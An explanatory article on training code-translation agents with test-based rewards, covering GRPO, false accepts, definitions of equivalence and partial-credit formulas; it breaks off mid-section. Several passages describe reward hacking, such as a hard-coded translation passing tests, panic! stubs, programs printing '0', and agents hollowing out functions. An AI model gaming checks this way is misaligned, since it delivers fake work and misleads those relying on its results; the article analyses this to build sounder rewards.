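# Verifiable rewards for code translation agents, and where test-based checks fail

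## Translation agents and rewards that a program can check

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language while preserving its behavior. People have done this by hand and with rule-based converters for decades, but language models have done a growing share of the work since 2020. Most systems that now translate large programs are agents. A translation agent is a language model that reads the original program (the source), writes a version in another language (the target), and can run tools and revise its work over many steps before submitting a result.

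Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an automatic check computes the score, such as running the target program against a test suite, the score is a verifiable reward. It is inexpensive to compute and needs no human reader. However, training then has no other definition of success, so if the check passes bad translations, the model can learn to write them.

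### What a translation agent does

Memory safety is a common reason to translate code. In languages such as C and Zig, the programmer decides when a program releases memory, and a mistake can crash the program or open it to attack. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could fail this way. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) gave this as his reason for moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Many of the bugs his team kept fixing came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice, or forgetting to release it.

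Other projects translate code to make it faster. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes translating the interface through which customers' software reaches the company's models. Traffic on it grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and a Rust version would need far less processor time per request than the Python one. Others move programs out of languages that few people still write. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the company moved a 40,000-line simulator of underground reservoirs from Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. Banks have a similar problem with COBOL, and Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* that OpenAI now offers its models for such migrations.

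A model can translate a short function in one pass, but a whole codebase takes several stages, which Anthropic describes in its guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. The agents first write a rulebook for translating the old language's types and idioms into the new one, and map which files depend on which. They then translate many files in parallel, while other instances of the model look for faults. Next, they compile the result, and each error becomes a task for an agent to fix. Once the program builds, the agents start it and repair the crashes. Last, they run the tests and trace each failure by comparing the two codebases. In the Bun project, the compiler produced about 16,000 errors at one point, and two days of test runs and repairs reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23.

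Here, the agent uses compilers and tests as feedback. It reads an error message and edits a file, but the underlying model doesn't change. The same tools can also supply a reward for training the model, and for that use they must be more reliable. A developer who watches one migration can notice a bad habit and forbid it, as Sumner did when agents emptied out functions to make them compile, but a training run scores far more attempts than anyone will read.

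By late 2026, agents had translated programs as large as major commercial systems. Sumner's agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) reports that GitHub ported the runtime of its Copilot coding agent to 800,000 lines of production Rust, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) puts the time at about 14.5 weeks. But success is not routine, and the best score at the end of October was 69.83% on Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark in which models reimplement working programs in another language.

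Rule-based translators came first. C2Rust, for example, converts C to Rust construct by construct. Its output compiles, but *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) notes that it relies heavily on raw pointers and on unsafe blocks, where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its memory checks. TransCoder, a neural model from 2020, learned to translate single functions without paired examples of the same code in two languages. Its successor, TransCoder-ST, used unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, but only to select training examples. In *CoTran*, first posted in 2023, Jana, Jha and colleagues moved the checks into the training loop. Their model translated whole programs between Java and Python, and its reward came from a compiler and automatically generated tests. From Python to Java, 48.68% of its translations passed the evaluation tests, compared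 with 38.26% for the nearest competing tool. Later systems, such as AlphaTrans (2025), attempted to translate entire repositories, where each translated file has to fit with all the others.

### Attempt, check, score, update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps. The model attempts a task, here a translation. A checker compiles the translated program and runs it on the tests. The result is converted to a number, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. The checker is an ordinary program, whereas earlier practice relied on a learned reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey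 of errors in such checkers, trace the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The update step needs a standard for what counts as a high score. A pass on a trivial function deserves little reinforcement, while a pass on a task that the model nearly always fails deserves a good deal. Older algorithms trained a further network, the value model, to estimate the score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average score of that group serves as the standard. Each attempt receives an advantage, which sets how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes the model:

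advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model translates one program eight times and two of the translations pass. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, so training makes the passing translations more likely and the failing ones less likely. If only one attempt passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. All eight attempts often fail on large programs, which is one reason designers give partial credit.

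The formula uses only the rewards and never the code itself, so GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi write, "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes because of a gap in the tests, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight when rewards are 0 or 1.

### Why translation seems made for such rewards

Code translation starts from a program that already runs, so you can find out what the target program should do on an input by running the source program on it and recording the result. This makes the source program a test oracle, meaning that it provides the expected results for tests, and it can provide as many as the budget allows. Most programming tasks start instead from a description in ordinary language, which somebody has to turn into tests, and those tests reflect that person's interpretation of the description.

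A program can check a translation even when the original code has no tests. The simulator in the Fortran project had no test suite, so Mistral's engineers had agents insert lines that saved the values of variables as the old program ran. One line recorded a gas density of 42.71834, which the corresponding C++ module then had to reproduce. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, ran COBOL programs beside the Java that a model had generated from them, while an agent searched for inputs that would reach unexecuted code. On a production-like program, the search covered 91.90% of the branches, the points where execution can go one way or another. The two versions agreed on every accepted test case.

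In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming and made the same recommendation for translation, that execution should be the primary reward wherever tests can check that behaviour has stayed the same. Code completion often yields fragments that cannot run, so its rewards have to rely on similarity to a reference text instead.

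It is difficult to check that a translated program behaves like the original, for two reasons. First, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. Test runs can prove that two programs differ but cannot in general prove that they are the same, so Jana and colleagues claimed only that their translations gave equivalent results on a test suite. Second, checking a translation can be harder in practice than writing it. Anthropic observes that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and that large migrations have depended on this. For its own live service, however, checking was harder. The model wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week, but it was harder to establish that this version matched the old one, because users of a live system come to rely on quirks that no test covers.

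### False accepts, false rejects and reward hacking

A one-line function can show how a check goes wrong. The Python function below takes a time in seconds, counted from some starting moment, and returns the number of the minute it falls in. Three Rust translations follow.

```
def minute(t): return t // 60                               # source

fn minute(t: i64) -> i64 { t.div_euclid(60) }               // A
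fn minute(t: i64) -> i64 { t / 60 }                         // B
fn minute(t: i64) -> i64 { if t == 150 { 2 } else { 0 } }   // C
```

Suppose the test suite has three cases, with the inputs 0, 59 and 150 and the expected results 0, 0 and 2. All three translations pass and earn a reward of 1. Translation A is correct for every time that fits in Rust's 64-bit integer type. Translation B, which looks the most literal, rounds differently from the original because Python's `//` rounds down and Rust's `/` rounds towards zero. For a time 30 seconds before the start, Python gives −1 and translation B gives 0. Translation C reproduces the three expected results without doing any division, and it is wrong for almost every other input.

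A check makes a false accept when it passes a wrong translation, as it does here with B and C, and a false reject when it fails a right one. Suppose the tests compared printed output character by character, and A left out a line break that the Python program prints at the end. A would fail, but this would be a false reject only if the translation didn't have to preserve the line break. Gupta and Joshi call the two errors false positives and false negatives. They define the false positive rate as the probability of a reward of 1 given that the answer is wrong, and the false negative rate as the probability of a reward of 0 given that it is right.

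A check is sound if it never gives a false accept, for a stated meaning of "same behaviour". A check that rejects everything is sound, so a useful check must also give few false rejects. The three tests above are unsound. A fourth test at −30 would catch both B and C, but a version of C with one more special case would pass all four. Testing every possible input would be sound for this function, but there are 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second. For most programs, a sound check therefore has to analyse the code instead of only sampling its behaviour.

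Translation C is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The term applies whether or not anything like an intention lies behind the behavior. Translation B is an ordinary mistake that a careful human might make, but it gets the same reward as C, so GRPO reinforces both equally. Jana and colleagues saw the risk of reward hacking early. They worried that a model rewarded for code that compiles might submit a dummy "Hello, World" program, so they added a penalty for translations of implausible length.

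False accepts can damage training more when a model can learn to trigger them than when they occur at random. In Gupta and Joshi's reading of 58 studies, random errors mostly slow learning. Lv flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built a checker for arithmetic tasks with a flaw the model could learn to exploit: it wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, 0.6% of first attempts were correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

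The gaps in a fixed test suite are of this second sort because they stay the same from one attempt to the next. As long as no test contains a negative time, B and C pass on every attempt. Whether training settles on such a program depends on how often the model produces it, since GRPO can only reinforce programs that appear in a group. The harm is sometimes slight. In Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, also included in the survey, the training reward was inflated but accuracy on held-out problems did not change.

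## Deciding what counts as the same behaviour

A check is sound only for a stated meaning of "same behaviour", so whoever builds a reward has to define that meaning before choosing a tool. Heumann's team had not defined it when they had AI agents rebuild the C++ source of an old first-person shooter from the finished program (*500+ Billion Tokens Later*, 2026). After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game, and it started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used wrong types and memory layouts, invented some logic and removed some of the original.

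One agent reviewed the others' work, and it let many of these errors through. Heumann attributes this to the team never having defined correctness. The team also wanted a modernised, portable game, so a deviation from the original could pass as an improvement. The reviewer tended to accept whatever justification the other agents had written in their comments.

### From identical bytes to a tolerance

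The team then chose the strictest definition available, identical machine code. The aim of matching decompilation is to write source code that compiles to exactly the bytes of the finished program under the original compiler and settings. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, an account of work on the racing game Snowboard Kids 2, defines a match as the same instructions in the same order, using the same registers. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes agents' recent success at this work to the unambiguous pass or fail result, which lets them retry for hours without a human grader. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that 99% of the game's functions are now present in Heumann's project and 83% match byte for byte.

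A program whose bytes all match the original's does the same things on the same machine, at the same speed. But requiring a byte match also rejects a great many programs that behave correctly. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) relays Heumann's warning that the method is brittle when a compiler's output varies, even if behaviour stays the same. Byte matching is also useless for most translation, since a C compiler and a Rust compiler produce different binaries from programs that do the same job.

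A looser definition compares only what a user or another program can observe, so the translation can organise its code in any way. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to 21 real projects. For a command-line tool, its tests supply arguments and input, then compare the output and the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. For a web service, the tests send requests and compare the responses. Li, Ahmed and colleagues removed tests of internal debugging features and platform-specific behaviour, and the original program had to pass every remaining test.

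Exact equality of outputs is still too strict for much scientific code. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits, and a compiler or library that reorders a sum changes the result slightly. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested the published output of eleven translation systems and allowed for this in four of them. If the source returns s and the target returns t, his rule amounts to:

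|t − s| ≤ 10⁻⁶ × max(1, |s|)

For the Fortran 77 reservoir simulator, Mistral checked numerical agreement on the final results and on a set of intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers had picked out as critical. A test framework loaded values saved from the old program into the C++ version, so a module could start from them without rounding differences carried over from earlier modules.

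Mistral defined agreement as numerical equality, but a test for equality also needs a stated precision. The recorded gas density, 42.71834, has seven significant digits, which is about as many as a 32-bit number can hold, and Fortran normally stores real variables in 32 bits. The C++ function that Mistral shows for the same quantity returns a 64-bit number, which holds about sixteen digits. The two programs could therefore agree on the first seven digits and differ after that. Mistral is a vendor describing its own project, so its account is better evidence of how to build such a harness than of how many errors one catches.

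A tolerance also lets small differences add up over successive translations. If a team translates Fortran to C++ and later C++ to Rust, each step can stay within the limit while the Rust program differs from the original Fortran by more than the limit.

### Equivalence and refinement

To define the remaining options exactly, let Beh(P, x) be the set of behaviours an observer might see when program P runs on input x. Each behaviour is a combination of output, exit code and written files, or a crash, or a run that never ends. The set can have more than one member because a program may be free to behave in several ways, for instance when its threads can finish in any order. Let S be the source program, T the target program, and D the set of inputs that matter.

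```
T is equivalent to S:   Beh(T, x) = Beh(S, x)   for every x in D
T refines S:            Beh(T, x) ⊆ Beh(S, x)   for every x in D
```

Equivalence requires the target to have exactly the same possible behaviours as the source, while refinement requires only that the target do nothing the source could not have done. The two definitions mean the same thing for a program with one possible behaviour per input.

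Requiring equal outputs and requiring refinement can give different verdicts when the source language leaves a program's behaviour open, as C often does. The C standard defines no result for some operations, such as reading past the end of an array, and this is called undefined behaviour. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, model it by making Beh(S, x) contain every behaviour, so any target refines the source on such an input. They also compared their tool with an older one, VERT, which requires equal outputs. VERT therefore rejected 32 correct refinements, including cases where the C had undefined behaviour and the Rust panicked (stopped with an error).

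The set of behaviours has to include crashing and running forever. Otherwise, a target that hangs would have an empty set of behaviours, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, that target would refine any source.

Whether a translation is correct can also depend on the choice of D. Kim and colleagues found a C program that stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. Given a string of 2³² + 3 characters, it computes a length of 3 and copies three characters, while the Rust version goes through the whole string and panics. This difference counts as an error if D includes four-gigabyte strings, but not if the contract rules out inputs that long. In two other translations, the C returned a null pointer when memory ran out and the Rust panicked. Kim and colleagues counted both translations as incorrect, but accepted that a developer might want to allow them.

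No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, because it could then be used to decide whether any program P finishes on any input w, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. It would only have to compare two programs, one that runs P on w, discards P's output and then prints 0, and another that prints 0 immediately. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P finishes on w. The same construction rules out an algorithm for refinement.

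Real computers have finite memory, so whether two programs behave the same is decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to search. A checker can still settle many pairs of programs if it is allowed to sometimes return no answer. Kim and colleagues proved 486 of 519 translations of small C programs correct, and their tool was inconclusive on seven. A reward built on such a checker therefore needs a score for "unknown" results.

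### Adding two integers

The C function below adds two signed integers, which are 32 bits wide on common machines. Three Rust versions differ in how they handle overflow, which happens when the sum is too large or too small to fit in 32 bits.

```
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }                       // source, C

fn add(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a.wrapping_add(b) }           // wraps
fn add(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a.checked_add(b).unwrap() }   // panics
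fn add(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a.saturating_add(b) }         // saturates
```

The wrapping, panicking and saturating versions all return the sum if it fits in a signed 32-bit integer. For 2,147,483,647 + 1, which does not fit, the wrapping version returns −2,147,483,648, the panicking version stops, and the saturating version returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value available. The C standard leaves this addition undefined, but compilers usually emit a plain add instruction, which wraps.

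| Meaning of "same" | Wraps | Panics | Saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical machine code | possible | no | no |
| Same output as the compiled C program | yes | no | no |
| Same output within 10⁻⁶ | yes | no | no |
| Equivalent under the C standard, all inputs | no | no | no |
| Equivalent under the C standard, inputs without overflow | yes | yes | yes |
| Refines the source under the C standard, all inputs | yes | yes | yes |

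Equivalence over all inputs rejects all three Rust versions because the C function may do anything on overflow, while each Rust function does one particular thing. Refinement accepts all three but would also accept a fourth that deleted the user's files on overflow. A developer who wants overflow to stop the program has to add that requirement to the contract, since the C source does not contain it.

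All three versions pass a test with small numbers. If a test computes 2,147,483,647 + 1 and takes its expected value from the compiled C program, that value is −2,147,483,648, and only the wrapping version passes. Under refinement, the other two failures are false rejects, and a model trained on many such tests would learn to wrap everywhere. The expected value may also be unstable, because an optimising compiler can assume that signed overflow never happens and simplify the surrounding code. Hassnain therefore counted a difference only on inputs where the C program passed sanitizers (which report undefined operations as a program runs) under two compilers and gave the same result at three optimisation levels.

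The most literal translation, `a + b`, handles overflow differently depending on the build mode. According to *RustyDL* (2026), a paper on verifying Rust programs, it panics in debug mode and wraps in release mode, where Rust omits the overflow check. Hassnain rechecked 88 crashes and wrong outputs by rebuilding the Rust in the other mode. 86 remained, and the two that disappeared were overflow panics. A contract should therefore also name the build mode.

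Even a tool designed to check refinement can raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues compare the two programs after compiling both to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. By then, the C compiler has sometimes replaced undefined overflow with ordinary wrapping. Of the 26 counterexamples their tool reported, 20 were false alarms caused by this replacement.

### Where languages disagree

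Differences in integer width can break a translation even when the original code doesn't overflow. One C function in Hassnain's study packs four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting them 0, 8, 16 and 24 places. C widens each byte before the shift. The Rust version shifted each byte while it was still in an 8-bit type, where a wrapping shift by a multiple of 8 has no effect, so it added the bytes unshifted. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returned 337 instead of 775,475,992.

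Text is another common source of differences. A C string can hold any bytes, but a Rust string must be valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of Unicode. C's number-reading functions accept " 12" with its leading space, but Rust's standard parser rejects it. Hassnain found 26 defective translations that the ACTOR system had counted as correct. Of these, 14 differed from the C only in how they read numbers, and 9 crashed on missing input or text that was not UTF-8. Others spelled NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", differently. Python's JSON library writes é as `\u00e9` by default, while Rust's usual library writes the letter itself, so the outputs match only if the test parses them before comparing.

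Sometimes a translation behaves differently because of a library the program depends on. Go's and Rust's regular-expression engines support different syntax, so a search pattern copied from one to the other can fail or match the wrong text. Two agents running GPT-5.2 passed only 2.9% and 5.7% of the tests when they translated gitleaks, a tool that finds leaked passwords in code, and Li and colleagues attribute these results to this mismatch. But two agents running Claude Opus 4.5 passed 91.4% and 94.3% of the same tests, so a translator can work around it. The website generator hugo was harder because no template library in the target language fully reproduced Go's, and the best translation passed 46% of the tests.

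Iteration order matters whenever a program prints the contents of a collection. A Python dictionary keeps its entries in insertion order, whereas Rust's standard hash map can return them in a different order on each run. Threads cause the same problem on a larger scale. One recorded run of a concurrent program shows only one of the behaviours in Beh(S, x), so a test that requires exactly that run will reject targets that do something else the source permits. The size of an observable step also matters. Kim and colleagues note that a translation may read a file in one call where the source used several, and their method would treat these as different behaviours.

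Python and Rust programs also fail differently. By default, an uncaught error ends a Python program with exit code 1, and a panic ends a Rust program with 101. Scripts often act on exit codes, but few depend on the wording of an error message, and Hassnain did not count a difference as a defect if it appeared only in the error output. Panics are more serious when a project moves to Rust piece by piece. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) points out that a panic crossing from Rust into the remaining C code is undefined behaviour, so fixing one C bug can introduce another.

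Of these definitions, only identical machine code covers speed. Heumann's agents replaced direct reads of the game's configuration variables with hash-table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The lookups could return the same values, so a contract that covers speed needs an explicit limit and a separate measurement.

### When the source has bugs

If the source program is the oracle, a translation that fixes one of its bugs fails the test. Of the 160 defects Hassnain counted, 12 were cases where the Rust translation followed a bug fix or a previously recorded expected output instead of the C program. Using the same rule as a reward would train a model to reproduce bugs.

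Preserving the original program's bugs can still be the right rule. Users may depend on them, and a migration that changes no behaviour is easier to check than one that mixes translation with repair. Heumann's team came to this view and put off modernising the game until they had recovered its original behaviour.

Requiring a translation to preserve the original's bugs is harder to defend when the bug is a security hole. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. One of the C programs sends out an 84-byte record after filling in only part of it, so the rest can expose old kernel memory. The paper therefore defines a conditional equivalence, in which the two programs must agree on every input that meets a safety condition. The condition is that calls to the kernel's helper functions succeed and unwritten memory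 contains zeros. A Rust version that fills the unwritten part of the record with zeros then counts as equivalent, even though it removes the leak.

Other bugs affect ordinary runs, and no such condition can exclude them. Another of the C programs measured the size of a pointer instead of the 16-byte name it pointed to, so it cut command names to eight bytes. When the checker finds a difference like this, a language model judges whether the translation or the source is at fault. A translation error goes back for repair, while a suspected source bug stops the process so that a developer can look at it. To get a proof, the developer then has to fix the C and compare the Rust with the corrected version. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs this way, and the programs' maintainers have fixed eight. The procedure would be riskier inside a training loop, because a translation model could gain reward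 by getting the judge to classify its mistakes as source bugs.

If the contract doesn't cover a case, the rule for that case depends on how the test harness happens to compare programs. A harness that compares only exit codes ignores all printed output. One that compares entire logs can reject everything. The released check for RustMap, another system in Hassnain's study, did this and found a difference in every program. The reward applies the harness's accidental rule to every attempt, so training pushes the model to follow it.

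Rules written in advance still leave some doubtful cases. Hassnain added three of his five grounds for excluding a difference after seeing cases that needed them. When he labelled 12 cases without seeing an AI assistant's labels, the two sets of labels differed on whether 2 of the cases should count. Compiling the source program with different compilers and optimisation levels, and running it repeatedly, exposes some of these gaps before training starts. Where the source program's own results differ, requiring an exact match with one recorded result is the wrong test.

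## Turning test results into a reward

A test run produces a list of passes and failures, but a training algorithm needs a single number. If a translation passes k of n tests, there are two simple ways to score it:

```
all-or-nothing:   R = 1 if k = n, otherwise 0
pass rate:        R = k / n
```

Published rewards for translation start from one of these formulas, and several add terms for compiler errors, output length or the quality of the model's reasoning. The five systems described here trained small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and scored one finished translation at a time. A developer training an agent can use the same formulas by running the tests on the agent's final submission.

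### All-or-nothing rewards

Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025) describe OORL, a system that uses the all-or-nothing formula, in *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*. They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, to train the model Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems with unit tests. The model had to translate Python and C++ programs into six languages. A translation earned 1 if it followed the requested format, compiled and passed every test, and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the model's average score on a translation benchmark rose from 50.96% to 58.46%.

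How much harm a false accept does under GRPO depends on the other attempts in the group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage formula becomes simpler. If m of the G attempts at a task pass, then:

```
advantage of each pass    =  √((G − m) / m)
advantage of each failure = −√(m / (G − m))
```

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two are correct, one is a false accept and five fail. The three that pass each get an advantage of √(5/3), or about +1.29, and each failure gets about −0.77. Two thirds of the total positive advantage goes to correct translations. On a harder task, the false accept might be the only pass. It would then get the +2.65 from the earlier example, and all of the positive advantage would go to a wrong program.

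False accepts also make up a larger share of the passes on hard tasks. Suppose a model passes the tests with a wrong program in 2% of its attempts on every task. On an easy task, where half its attempts are right, about 4% of its passes are false accepts. On a hard task, where only 0.5% of its attempts are right, 80% of its passes are false accepts. Passes are rare on such hard tasks, so a developer could run a slower, stronger check on each one before rewarding it.

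Part of the effect comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. RLOO, a similar algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but does not divide. In the two groups above, it would give the false accept advantages of 0.71 and 1.00, a 40% increase, whereas under GRPO the advantage doubles.

### Credit for each test passed

When no attempt in a group passes every test, partial credit can still rank the failures. In *EffiReasonTrans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the pass rate as a reward, so a translation that passes 6 of 10 tests gets a reward of 0.6. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,023 examples made from 180 functions, each with at least ten tests and versions in Python, Java and C++. To make the model respond faster, they added a second reward that discouraged long answers. This reward was highest for an output about as long as the reference,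 0.1 for one well beyond that length, and zero for one that was shorter than the reference or over a fixed maximum.

TRAVEL, a C-to-Rust system, adds a penalty for getting nothing right. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, define its execution reward as:

```
r_exec = −1       if the Rust does not compile or passes no test
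r_exec = k / n    otherwise
```

Each C function has five tests. A language model writes the inputs, and the original C program supplies the expected outputs. The reward is −1 if a translation passes no tests, 0.2 if it passes one, and 1 if it passes all five, so passing the first test adds 1.2 while passing the other four adds only 0.8.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEPIVOT*, also pay generously for the first passes, but they do it with a curve. If x is the pass rate, the reward is:

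```
R = (1 − λ^(−x)) / (1 − λ^(−1)) + R₀,    with λ > 1
```

R₀ is a bonus for following the requested format, and λ controls how steeply the curve rises at the start. With λ = 10, for example, passing half the tests earns 0.76 before the bonus, and passing four out of five earns 0.94. The reasoning is that a program that fails every test probably lacks the main logic, while one that passes some tests has it and misses only corner cases. The second kind should be easier to correct, so the reward encourages the model to produce more of them. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 Python programs for each of nine target languages. Language models wrote the test inputs, and the team ran the Python programs to get the outputs, discarding any program whose output changed between two runs.

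The table below compares these formulas on one group of eight translation attempts, each run on five tests. One attempt is correct, three contain the same mistake and pass four tests, and four pass none. The figures are GRPO advantages, calculated with λ = 10 and without TRAVEL's other reward term.

| Reward | Right | Wrong, passes 4 of 5 | Wrong, passes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
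| Pass rate | +1.34 | +0.87 | −0.99 |
| Pass rate, −1 for no passes | +1.16 | +0.94 | −1.00 |
| CodePivot's curve | +1.10 | +0.96 | −1.00 |

The all-or-nothing reward makes the three mistaken translations less likely. Every form of partial credit makes them more likely, and together they have a larger effect on training than the one right translation. Partial credit therefore rewards programs that handle only the easy cases. For example, the Rust function from earlier that rounds negative times the wrong way would earn 0.8 under the pass rate if one test in five used a negative time.

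When only one attempt in a group passes any tests, GRPO also gives it the same advantage however many it passes. If one of eight attempts passes a single test and the others pass none, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had passed all five tests. On a task the model cannot yet solve, a program that handles only an easy case can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a complete solution would be.

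The pass rate favours a partly correct program only while the model still writes worse ones for the same task, so the preference for easy-case programs need not last. Suppose the model improves until five attempts in a group are correct and the other three pass only four tests. The correct ones then get +0.77 and the others −1.29, under both the pass rate and the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards also give matching values in any other group where each attempt either passes every test or gets the same lower score.

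### Whether partial credit helps

A controlled comparison found little lasting benefit from rewarding the pass rate, although it tested writing programs from descriptions, not translating them. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a pass-rate reward and with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping other settings the same. On their main model, the pass-rate reward led early in training but lost its lead. By the end, 40.9% of single attempts were fully correct, compared with 40.6% under the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts at each problem, the pass-rate model solved 55.6% of problems and the all-or-nothing model solved 57.6%. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the all-or-nothing reward was also ahead on single attempts, by 46.4% to 44.2%.

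The pass rate did supply more information, since 77.5% of the groups with any differences in reward contained at least three distinct scores. But according to Li, Liu and colleagues, it is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A brute-force program can pass many tests and still need a complete redesign, while a nearly finished program can fail most of them because of one small fault. In translation, for example, a Rust program that is correct except that it prints `true` where Python prints `True` could fail every test that compares printed output. When a group contains several partly right programs and no complete one, the updates can also point in different directions and largely cancel out.

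CodePivot provides a direct comparison on translation. Li, Jiang and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model, which passed 51.96% of 900 tasks, and trained it further with four different rewards:

| Reward | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.56% |
| Curve that pays little for partial success | 60.89% |
| Pass rate | 61.26% |
| Curve that pays generously for partial success | 64.67% |

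The first three results differ by only about six tasks, consistent with the finding that the plain pass rate and the all-or-nothing reward produce nearly the same final results. The generous curve gained about 31 tasks over the plain pass rate. It helped most on Haskell, the model's weakest target language, where the result rose from 27.33% to 35.33%, but it did worse than the pass rate on Rust (49.67% compared with 53.67%). The team trained only one model per reward, so another training run might change the order. The results are a reason to try generous partial credit when a model rarely succeeds, but they don't show that it is a better default.

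A developer can also adjust how much each test counts. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that rewards based on partial success have a built-in "cardinality bias", and replaces the count of passed tests with a sum weighted by each test's difficulty. Such weights could stop ten easy tests from outweighing one hard one. But when Li, Liu and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty, 40.4% of single attempts were correct, no better than with the simpler rewards. When they used the pass rate for the first third of training and the all-or-nothing reward after that, the result was 40.6%.

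Partial credit is riskier when a program can earn it without passing any test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), on code generation, gives 0.6 to any program that runs and prints something, and only the remaining 0.4 depends on tests. This was meant to reduce the number of programs with no output, but a program that prints one arbitrary word also gets 0.6. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to write Lua received a much smaller partial reward, 0.2, if its program ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. During training, the partial reward grew faster than the full one, and some programs just printed "0" regardless of the problem.

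### Rewards that add other signals

Compiler errors are an obvious addition, because a program that does not compile cannot pass a test. DepTrans, another C-to-Rust system, gives credit for getting closer to compiling. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, define the reward as:

```
R = α × 1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + β × alignment
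```

For 2,370 single functions, the alignment term is the test pass rate. For 310 samples from larger repositories, which the team could not run, it is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code's text and structure resemble a reference translation. A program that behaves wrongly can score high on CodeBLEU, and a correct program written differently can score low, so the reward does not check behaviour for these samples.

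The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different weights on the reward terms. With the compile term alone, 97.9% of its translations compiled and none were correct, because the model had learned to write trivial function bodies such as a call to `panic!`. With equal weights, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct. Doubling the weight on alignment gave 40.8% correct, and using alignment alone gave 39.8%. The test set had 145 samples, so these two results trail equal weights by only four or five programs, too few to show which weights are best.

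Equal weights still leave an incentive to write empty functions. For a function with tests, a stub that compiles but passes no tests earns 1 + 0 = 1. A serious attempt with one compiler error cannot run, so it earns 0.5. A correct translation earns 2, which is presumably why the model did not settle on stubs. But on a task where every serious attempt fails to compile, GRPO would favour the stub. Multiplying the two terms would remove this incentive, but it would also give no credit for progress until the program passes a test.

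TRAVEL's second term scores the reasoning that the model writes before the Rust code. To get training data for this term, Luo and colleagues had a model explore many lines of reasoning for each C function. Each line that ended in a translation passing all five tests scored +1, every other one scored −1, and the system averaged these results over the steps they shared. A second model then learned to predict the averages from the C code, the reasoning and the Rust. The final reward gives both terms equal weight:

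```
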